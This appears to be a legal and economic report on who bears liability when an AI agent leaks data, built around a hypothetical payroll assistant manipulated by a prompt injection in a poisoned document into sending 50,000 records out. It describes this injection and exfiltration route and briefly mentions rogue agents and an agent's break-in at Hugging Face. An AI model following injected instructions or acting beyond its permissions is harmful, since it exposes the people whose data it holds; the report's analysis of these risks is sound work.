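Even if a contract doesn't cap the vendor's liability, it may still exclude certain kinds of loss. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), hackers had broken into an email marketing company, and a customer sued over the lost value of its mailing list. The Eleventh Circuit treated this as a consequential loss, which the contract excluded. To avoid a similar dispute, a customer can insist on a clause that names the costs it expects after a breach, such as notification, credit monitoring and claims by the people affected. Even with that clause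 and no cap, the customer of a small vendor can recover only what the vendor and its insurer are able to pay.

### Indemnities in the vendor's favour

The employees might sue the vendor directly, as victims of the MOVEit breach sued Progress. The cap would not protect the vendor from these claims, but an indemnity from the payroll firm might. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas summarises them, business customers are responsible for third-party claims involving the data they put in or their violations of Anthropic's policies. If the employees won a further $4 million from the vendor, and the vendor could recover it from the payroll firm under a similar clause, the firm's loss would rise from $9.4 million to $13.4 million.

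Courts in the United States and England generally want clear wording before they read an indemnity as covering a company's own negligence. The closed report would therefore give the payroll firm a good defence. A vendor that built its assistant on Claude would itself be Anthropic's customer and might have to cover claims against Anthropic.

Myerson's *Commercial Contracts in 2026* describes another common term, which makes the customer solely responsible for the accuracy and quality of inputs. The vendor might argue that the poisoned document was an input, and the payroll firm would have to pay lawyers to rebut this. That seems a poor reading of a clause about data quality, particularly if the vendor had advertised that the assistant could read outside documents.

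### When courts set a cap aside

Courts usually enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses, reasoning that the customer accepted more risk in return for a lower price. Most exceptions depend on how badly the supplier behaved. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), an alarm company's dispatcher mistakenly treated a building's fire alarm as out of service and ignored several signals from the building. New York's highest court held that a jury could find gross negligence, which would defeat the company's contractual protection. Gross negligence means something close to reckless indifference, so an ordinary mistake in sorting vulnerability reports would not defeat a cap.

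California does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. Its Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that this rule also applies to limits on damages. The parties can still limit damages for a breach of contract, even a deliberate one, if the supplier violated no separate legal duty. The payroll firm would need to show that the vendor wilfully injured it, and a decision to close a report would clearly not be enough.

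A dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike may show how a court applies such exceptions to software. A faulty CrowdStrike update disabled Delta's computers in July 2024, and Delta put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with its claim that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent in failing to test the update, without deciding whether the claim was true. The payroll firm could make a stronger allegation that its vendor knew of the risk, because the vendor had received a report of the exact weakness.

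English courts can also ask whether a cap was reasonable when the parties signed the contract. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, they consider the supplier's resources and the insurance it could have bought. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software caused a council to miscalculate its local tax, and the supplier relied on a £100,000 cap. The Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the cap was unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. A payroll firm that accepted a well-insured vendor's standard terms could make the same argument, though it would be harder for a large customer that had negotiated the cap.

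### Permissions and behaviour

The vendor argues for the cap because the customer decides which records the agent can read, and so how much harm a leak could do. The vendor charges the same fee whether the assistant handles holiday dates or identity numbers, and it may not know which. If it had to cover a $10 million loss for each customer, it would need to charge much more than $600,000, even to customers whose data is harmless. The payroll firm can limit the assistant's access and buy insurance for its own risks.

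Clifford Chance objects that the vendor "to a large degree, controls whether the AI agent behaves", within the permissions that the customer set, while the customer bears the legal consequences. This objection is strongest when the vendor knows something that the customer doesn't. A payroll firm that knew about the closed report might have kept the assistant away from identity numbers, so the vendor's silence undermines its argument that the customer chose the risk. That argument is fairer if the vendor explained the danger and offered a workable way to restrict the assistant.

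Contracts for AI agents may be starting to change. Software contracts usually make the customer responsible for how it uses the product. In *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thinks this often makes sense for a passive tool, but for agents it sees a move towards the terms of outsourcing contracts, with performance guarantees, broader indemnities and rights to audit the supplier. The payroll firm is an outsourcing company, so it probably already makes some of these promises to its own clients.

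Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, proposes that vendors should have a continuing contractual duty to monitor and test how an agent behaves. Under such a clause, a vendor that closed a report of a problem with the agent without investigating it could breach the contract before any data leaked. Customers also need the agent's logs and the vendor's cooperation to prove what happened, but Clifford Chance warns that many contracts provide neither.

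Clifford Chance expects vendors to offer better terms mainly to customers who spend heavily or buy bespoke systems. A firm paying $600,000 a year may have some bargaining power, but a small business buying an ordinary subscription will probably have to accept the standard terms. Clifford Chance advises customers with weak contracts to keep agents away from sensitive systems and require human review of important actions.

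### General liability exclusions

General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, but it also covers some harm from publishing material, including privacy violations. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for all these harms if they arise out of generative AI, while a narrower one removes it only for privacy and other publication harms. An assistant built on a language model would almost certainly count as generative AI.

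The new exclusions probably matter less to the payroll firm than they appear to. Insurers have had a standard exclusion for the disclosure of personal information since 2014, and many general liability policies already contain it, so the firm would have been unwise to rely on such a policy for a data breach even before 2026. The new exclusions matter more if an agent injures someone or damages property.

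Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most insurance for agents is still "silent", meaning that existing policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Silent cover can help a customer, but the insurer never priced the risk and has a strong incentive to dispute a large claim. The paper cites surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. This comparison probably overstates how badly the underwriters misjudged their customers, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature".

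### What cyber policies cover

Cyber insurance is a better fit for a leak. It typically covers forensic work, legal costs, system recovery and losses from business interruption, according to Rooprai and Saini's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Business interruption is commonly the largest part of a claim, but the payroll leak might not cause any. The firm would mainly need cover for its investigation and for claims by employees and clients.

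Most policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorised access to data. In the payroll example, the firm had authorised the assistant to read the records, so an insurer could argue that the access was authorised. The firm would reply that a criminal used the assistant to obtain the data without permission. The firm's argument seems stronger, though the policy's exact wording would matter. The incident at Meta, where an agent's bad advice exposed data to the company's own staff, would fit such a policy less easily because there was no attacker.

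MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording for autonomous systems, according to Rooprai and Saini. Munich Re, AXA XL and a specialist firm called Armilla AI sell policies for particular AI risks, such as false answers and poor performance. These policies may not cover data theft.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude some losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Three such companies account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one flaw could lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once. The exclusion is prudent for insurers but could hurt customers, because an insurer might describe a successful prompt injection as a failure of the model. To dispute this, the payroll firm would have to point to the assistant's unrestricted internet access, which was part of the vendor's product.

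Insurers do not yet seem to agree on which defences to require. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about an agent's safeguards, test it with simulated attacks and set prices accordingly. They also call for standard application forms and a common rating system for agents, which suggests that insurers have not yet settled on either. The lead author works for a company that specialises in insuring AI and would benefit from more of this work. An insurer covering the payroll assistant could usefully ask which addresses it can send data to and how many records it can open.

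A customer can lose its insurance cover if it gives a wrong answer on the application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, over its statement that it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers said the company protected only its firewall that way, and the two agreed to cancel the policy. A payroll firm would run a similar risk if it relied on a vendor's advertising when it told its insurer that its AI tools could not send data outside the firm.

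The closed report could also put the vendor's own insurance coverage at risk. Many professional liability policies exclude claims over problems that the policyholder knew about before the policy began and should have expected to lead to a claim. If the vendor closed the report and then renewed its policy without mentioning it, the insurer might refuse to pay. The vendor could respond that it receives hundreds of reports and did not expect this one to lead to a lawsuit.

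### Anthropic's disclosures to investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose the risks to their business. In a prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic said it could face claims from customers and users over agents that go rogue, according to the agency's *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The company also warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. In the company's view, it is unsettled whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else.

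The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. It warns that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Of the filing's 335 pages, 93 describe risks. Companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the length is little evidence of how likely any of them is. But customers' lawyers could quote the warning about caps against a vendor that presents its cap as beyond dispute.

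Anthropic's IPO filing also warns that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). A leak of 50,000 payroll records would be far smaller. The filing's disclosure of uncapped indemnities, which Sellers (2026) mentions in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, is more relevant to such a leak. These indemnities are probably promises to customers, in which case Anthropic already accepts unlimited liability for some claims. But vendors usually offer them for copyright claims, and a customer worried about leaks would need one that covers data.

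## Product liability and product security law

Product liability law lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer of a defective product even if the two have no contract. The liability is usually strict, so the payroll employees would have to show that the assistant was defective and harmed them, but not that the vendor was careless. In the EU, however, the claim would fail for most of the employees, because lawmakers decided that a leak is not the kind of harm for which a manufacturer must pay.

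### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. The old law did not mention software, and lawyers argued over whether it covered any software. Member states have to pass national laws to put the new directive into effect by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

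Article 4 of the directive lists software as a product. The recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but do not bind on their own, add that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The payroll vendor's duties under the GDPR depend on where the assistant runs, but the vendor is a manufacturer under the directive either way. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

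A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns French businesses. The payroll firm would become one if it offered the assistant to clients under its own name. The model developer can be liable as the maker of a component if a defect in the model made the whole product defective. The developer has a defence if the defect comes from the vendor's design, such as giving the agent unrestricted internet access. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, injured people can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

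Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new risk or increases an existing one. A routine patch would not qualify, but an update that let an assistant open web addresses for the first time might.

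### What makes an assistant defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use, the other products it is likely to connect to, and cybersecurity requirements. Weak cybersecurity alone can make a product defective. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

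Several of the vendor's usual arguments would fail. Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes the injured person no less because a third party contributed to the harm, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The payroll firm is also a third party, so its carelessness would not reduce an employee's claim. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 15 bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract.

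A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if it still controlled the software and the defect was the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that withholds them risks liability.

The vendor might also rely on Article 11, which exempts a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed, so it would not help with prompt injection, which programmers have discussed since 2022. The vendor's better argument is that the public cannot expect a degree of safety that no company knows how to provide. That might excuse the vendor for the injection, but not for letting the assistant send the file anywhere.

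### Getting the evidence

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Anyone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. These rules are a bigger change in countries such as Germany, where litigants have had limited access to each other's documents, than they would be in the United States. The payroll vendor would probably have to hand over the closed report and any internal discussion of it.

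Courts must also presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

These rules would be far more generous to an employee whose identity number a thief had used than the First Circuit was to the hospital patient in Puerto Rico. But the presumptions help only if the employee has suffered damage that the directive covers.

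### Whether a leak counts as damage

Article 6 gives a right to compensation for only three types of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The table shows how these limits apply to some things an agent might do.

| What the agent does | Covered? |
|---|---|
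| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, for any material loss |
| Sends the same photographs to a stranger | No |
| Deletes a company's payroll file | No, because the data are professional |
| Leaks an identity number that a thief uses to borrow money | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Leaks an address to a stalker, who injures someone | Yes, if the court accepts that the defect caused the injury |
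| Leaks records, causing an employee a diagnosed anxiety disorder | Possibly |

The European Parliament and Council of the EU left little doubt that they meant to exclude leaks. Recital 20 describes the destruction or corruption of data as "distinct from data leaks or breaches of data protection rules". Recital 24 adds that purely financial loss and privacy infringements should not trigger liability by themselves. A court could in theory depart from a recital, but Article 6 itself uses the word "only" to limit the types of damage that qualify for compensation.

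The payroll employees' best way around the limit is to claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder. The disorder would have to affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment, so ordinary worry about fraud would not qualify. The vendor would reply that the directive protects health and property, and that nobody expects payroll software to be "safe" in that sense. This argument might succeed, although the directive treats weak cybersecurity as a possible defect. Perhaps a handful of the 5,000 employees in the EU could bring such a claim.

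One reason for leaving out leaks is that the GDPR already gives people a right to compensation for them. But Article 82, which grants that right, does not apply to a vendor whose software runs on the payroll firm's own computers, so an EU employee would need a claim against the vendor under national law, such as negligence.

It is uncertain whether a member state could close this gap with its own strict liability rule. The directive forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient on the matters it covers. But in *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), a case about a hospital generator that caught fire, the Court of Justice let France apply similar no-fault rules to professional property, which the 1985 directive did not cover. A government could argue that the new directive likewise does not cover leaked data.

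### National laws before the deadline

Many member states were late in transposing the directive. By June 2026, Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania were among those that had published draft laws, according to Jones Day. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* had already reported the first adoption by a member state. That summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, while France was still consulting. Austria's consultation ran until 12 November, and five days before the deadline its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

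A country's delay in passing its law matters in practice because people cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until the law passes, the country's courts have to read the old rules in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. They could probably treat software as a product, but might find it harder to create a presumption of causation.

National laws will also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the draft laws differed on the defence for undiscoverable defects, non-financial harm and disclosure. None of these differences would make a data leak count as damage under the directive.

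Northern Ireland must also apply the directive under its post-Brexit arrangements. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers injury and damage to private property and does not clearly apply to software supplied online. The employees' claim would face the same objection in London as in Paris, as well as a dispute over whether the assistant is a product.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

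The EU's Cyber Resilience Act aims to prevent harm by regulating the security of "products with digital elements", which include both devices and software. It is a regulation, so it applies without national laws to implement it. Regulators enforce it, and it creates no right to compensation.

Most of the manufacturer's duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer will have to assess the product's security risks, sell it with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and limit the ways an attacker can get in. It must also handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. This includes testing the product regularly, fixing vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk, and providing security updates, which must be free in most cases. The manufacturer must also publish information about a vulnerability once a fix is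 available. The silence of GitHub, Anthropic and Google about the flaws in their coding agents would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover products already on sale. A manufacturer has to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

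| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the company becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month |

The payroll vendor would have to warn the authorities within a day of learning that an attacker had used the poisoned document to leak data. It would also have to inform affected users, so a deployer like the payroll firm might hear about the breach from the vendor rather than from its own employees. The researcher's report to the vendor would not have triggered the one-day deadline, because it described a demonstration rather than an attack.

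The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €50 million, compared with €40 million for poor security under Article 32 of the GDPR. National authorities can also order a manufacturer to correct a product or withdraw it from the market, which might worry a vendor more than the fine.

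The Act covers a manufacturer's remote processing if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If the payroll firm installs an assistant as a program, the Act therefore covers both the program and the vendor's servers behind it. The Act generally doesn't cover a service that customers use entirely through a web browser, although NIS2, a separate EU law on network security, covers many cloud providers. This is nearly the reverse of the GDPR, which puts the most duties on a vendor that hosts the assistant.

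Britain's nearest equivalent, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, requires makers of connected consumer devices to tell people how to report security problems. It applies to devices such as cameras and smart speakers, so it would not cover a payroll assistant sold as software.

### Whether a manufacturer can answer "out of scope"

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection easily fits this definition. A model's tendency to follow instructions in documents is a susceptibility, and the definition has no exception for behaviour that the vendor intended or cannot fully prevent. A leak through an image or a web address fits even more clearly, because the weakness is in ordinary software.

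The Act requires manufacturers to have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. It does not require a bug bounty, so manufacturers can still decide which reports earn a reward. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel of any kind for 96 AI vendors. Any of these vendors that sell covered products in the EU will need to create one.

A vendor can therefore lawfully call a vulnerability report "out of scope" if it means only that it will not pay for the report. Refusing to assess or address the vulnerability, whatever data it exposes, would probably break the Act, because the duty to fix a vulnerability depends on the risk and not on the vendor's list of categories. A vendor could lawfully close a report after finding that the risk was very low, preferably keeping a record of how it reached that view. If the weakness is in a component, such as another company's language model,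 the vendor must also report it to whoever makes or maintains the component.

Under these rules, Google would need to explain its reply about Gemini, "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", more fully. The Act requires manufacturers to address vulnerabilities, and restricting where a model can send data would be one way to do so. Atlassian's silence, as PromptArmor described it, would be harder to defend than a refusal with reasons.

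Regulators are very unlikely to read the Act's ban on "known exploitable vulnerabilities" as prohibiting the sale of every agent that reads outside text. A strict reading might have that effect, since language models are known to be vulnerable to injection. But the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. An injection that can change the wording of an answer but cannot get data out might pass, while the payroll assistant should fail because it could send 50,000 records anywhere.

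These handling duties will not apply to a product on the market before 11 December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it later. A vendor that closed a report as out of scope in 2026 would not have broken the Cyber Resilience Act by doing so, though it might have broken the GDPR.

### High-risk AI and the withdrawn liability directive

The EU's AI Act adds a cybersecurity duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is such an attempt. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

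This duty probably would not apply to the payroll assistant. The high-risk employment category covers systems that help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, or that evaluate workers' performance, and an assistant that answers questions about payslips does none of these. The same assistant would become high-risk if the vendor sold it to recommend who should get a bonus, because the classification depends on the decision a system influences, not the sensitivity of the data it can leak.

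In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law that might have helped with leaks, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims easier by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's failure and what its AI system did. It left the definition of damage to national law, so a country that compensates people for lost privacy could have applied it to a leak. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

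Some politicians want to try again to pass AI liability rules. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. A week later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that parliamentarians were split. A Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison is politically effective but doesn't quite illustrate the gap, because the new Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers and AI systems that injure people. Any new law would be more useful if it dealt with the harms the directive leaves out.

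The 2022 proposal would have helped the payroll employees only modestly. They would still have had to prove fault, and the link between the assistant's design and the leak is not the difficult part of their case.

### American courts and defective software

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law by the American Law Institute, defines a product as tangible property, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Courts have long distinguished a product from the ideas it contains. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that product liability law did not cover the information in the book. The court suggested that the law might cover software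 that fails to do its job.

Later courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that a formula used to advise judges on releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2023 a federal judge in California, hearing cases about teenagers and social media, assessed each app feature separately instead of deciding whether a whole app was a product. She asked whether each feature resembled a physical product or the expression of ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a boy who had died by suicide after using a chatbot, a Florida judge similarly let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

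A feature-by-feature approach favours people suing over an agent. A chatbot's statements are arguably expression, but sending a file to an outside address is a function, and a failure in it is much closer to a defect in a physical product than to harmful content in a book. The payroll vendor could still argue that it supplies a service, especially if it hosts the assistant and customizes it for each client.

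The employees would have to show a defect in the design. Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Texas law is stricter about the alternative, which must have been economically and technologically feasible and must not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness. A list of approved destinations would probably meet that standard for a payroll assistant but not for a research assistant.

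California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The vendor would have to justify unrestricted internet access, not the assistant as a whole, as under the FTC's test.

In most states, the safer-alternative test is so close to negligence that calling the liability "strict" is somewhat misleading. The plaintiff has to show that a sensible designer could have done better, but does not have to examine how the vendor behaved. If the researcher suggested a fix in the closed report, that fix might serve as the alternative design.

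American product liability law limits the harms it covers in much the same way as the European directive. Strict liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property, not purely financial loss, and most states restrict claims for distress without physical injury. An employee who lost savings to an identity thief would usually do better to sue in negligence, where some courts have allowed claims despite the economic loss rule.

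### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove much of this uncertainty by treating AI systems as products nationwide. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers. They could sue over careless design, missing warnings, broken promises or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Strict liability would apply only to the last of these. A deployer could be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Contract terms that waived users' rights or unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable.

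The bill would also count financial loss and psychological distress as harm. This would be the most important change for the payroll employees, because under existing product law the type of harm is a bigger obstacle for them than proving a defect. The vendor would probably count as a developer because it designed the assistant. The payroll firm only switched the assistant on, so the firm would probably not be liable under the bill.

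The newer SAFE AI Act would mainly regulate the most advanced models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties and incident reporting, and presents the bill as a minimum that states could exceed. A discussion draft followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call its liability regime ambitious because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

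That wording seems to fit OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face better than a prompt injection. In the payroll example, a criminal intended the leak and the model's developer did not, so the developer would certainly argue that the action was the criminal's. If a court disagreed, the SAFE AI Act could make the model developer liable, although under most existing law it is the company least likely to pay. A vendor that only built the assistant on another company's model might not be liable.

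Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a third bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). None of the three bills is law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and would have to be reintroduced. Even if the SAFE AI Act then passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, Hashim and colleagues note.

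### The payroll example under product law

| Law | Who could be liable | For what harm | Must fault be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Vendor, and the model developer if the model was defective | Diagnosed psychological illness or physical injury, but not the leak itself | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act (main duties from December 2027) | Vendor, unless the assistant is purely a web service | None needed, because the penalty is a fine | No harm or carelessness to prove, but a breach of duty |
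| AI Act, Article 15 | Probably nobody, because the assistant is not high-risk | None needed | Breach of duty |
| US state product liability | Vendor, and possibly the model developer | Injury and property damage, rarely financial loss | Not formally, but usually a safer alternative design |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Vendor, and possibly the model developer | Includes financial loss and distress | Depends on the claim |
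| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer of an advanced model | Unintended actions against third parties | Apparently not |

The Cyber Resilience Act may eventually help the employees indirectly. If the vendor had broken its duty to handle the report, a court applying the Product Liability Directive could presume the assistant defective, but only if that duty was meant to protect against the type of damage the employee suffered. An employee with an anxiety disorder could argue that it was, but the presumption would be irrelevant to a claim over a stolen identity number.

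National law may cover losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. In Germany, people can claim damages from a company that carelessly or deliberately breaks a statute meant to protect them. No court has decided whether the Cyber Resilience Act is such a statute, and a vendor would argue that it protects the security of products and networks in general. If German courts rejected that argument, an employee in Germany could sue a vendor for such losses even if the vendor had never handled any personal data.

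## How different liability rules would change a vendor's choices

A vendor deciding whether to fix a reported flaw can compare the cost of the fix with what it expects to lose by leaving the flaw alone. Liability rules change that expected loss. Economists who study accident law use this comparison to predict which precautions a company will take and whether it will offer a risky feature. They assume that the company wants to make money and can roughly estimate the odds of a loss, which are more realistic assumptions for a large software vendor than for most individuals.

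### The Hand formula

The comparison goes back to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour. The barge broke loose after two men from a tug carelessly adjusted its ropes, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

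Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose ($P$), the harm if it did ($L$) and the burden of adequate precautions ($B$). The owner is careless if $B < PL$. The comparison in Wyndham is a version of this test. Hand did not assign numbers to these variables. He accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and held only that somebody should have been aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

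A court applying the Hand formula to an AI agent may find some of the numbers it needs in the vendor's own files. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses. A vendor's tests of how often injections succeed could serve the same purpose.

Take an invented feature that lets an agent send data over the internet. It has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a leak, and a leak costs the affected people $20 million, so the expected harm is $400,000 a year. A defence such as a list of approved destinations costs $150,000 a year, including any loss of usefulness, and cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent. The formula gives

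$$\$150{,}000 < (0.02 - 0.005) \times \$20{,}000{,}000 = \$300{,}000$$

A vendor that leaves out this defence is negligent. The defence still leaves $100,000 of expected harm each year, and under a negligence rule a vendor that has it in place pays for none of that harm. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises the Hand formula for making third parties bear the remaining harm, since they may gain nothing from the feature.

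The formula also depends on adding up small losses. If the leak exposes 50,000 people, as in the payroll example, the average loss is $400 and each person's expected loss without the defence is only $8 a year. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues that courts should compare burdens and losses person by person, starting with whoever would bear the most on each side. That might help a sole trader who would have to pay the whole $150,000. It would help a large vendor much less, because each shareholder or customer would bear only a tiny part of the defence's cost, while the worst-hit victim of identity theft might lose thousands.

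### Keeping the feature or withdrawing it

The table shows the vendor's expected annual profit, assuming the feature earns $220,000 a year before these costs and the vendor pays in full for every leak it is liable for.

| Vendor's choice | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the feature without the defence | −$180,000 | −$180,000 |
| Offer it with the defence | $70,000 | −$30,000 |
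| Withdraw it | $0 | $0 |

Under a negligence rule, the vendor adds the defence and keeps the feature, but under strict liability it withdraws the feature because it would also have to pay for the $100,000 of harm that the defence cannot prevent.

Strict liability and negligence both make a company take the right amount of care, provided the court sets the standard correctly (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). But under negligence, a careful company isn't liable for the harm it still causes, so it ignores that harm and does too much of the risky activity. Shavell first developed this argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In the example, the defence and the remaining harm together cost $250,000 a year, more than the feature earns, so withdrawing it looks like the right result.

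Strict liability also requires less of a court, which has to measure the harm but doesn't have to judge the vendor's precautions. Under negligence, a vendor has little legal reason to improve precautions that a court cannot observe, such as how thoroughly its staff test a report before closing it. The effect on legal costs is less clear, because Shavell expects strict liability to produce more claims, but each one should be cheaper to resolve.

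For at least a decade, scholars have argued over which liability rule suits AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) names David Vladeck and Morgan among those who favour strict or product liability. The paper itself prefers a fault-based test where a court can reconstruct how the person and the AI system worked together, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where the evidence to do so is missing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers a truly strict rule still possible for AI, even though product liability has drifted towards negligence. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence but thinks its critics greatly outnumber its supporters.

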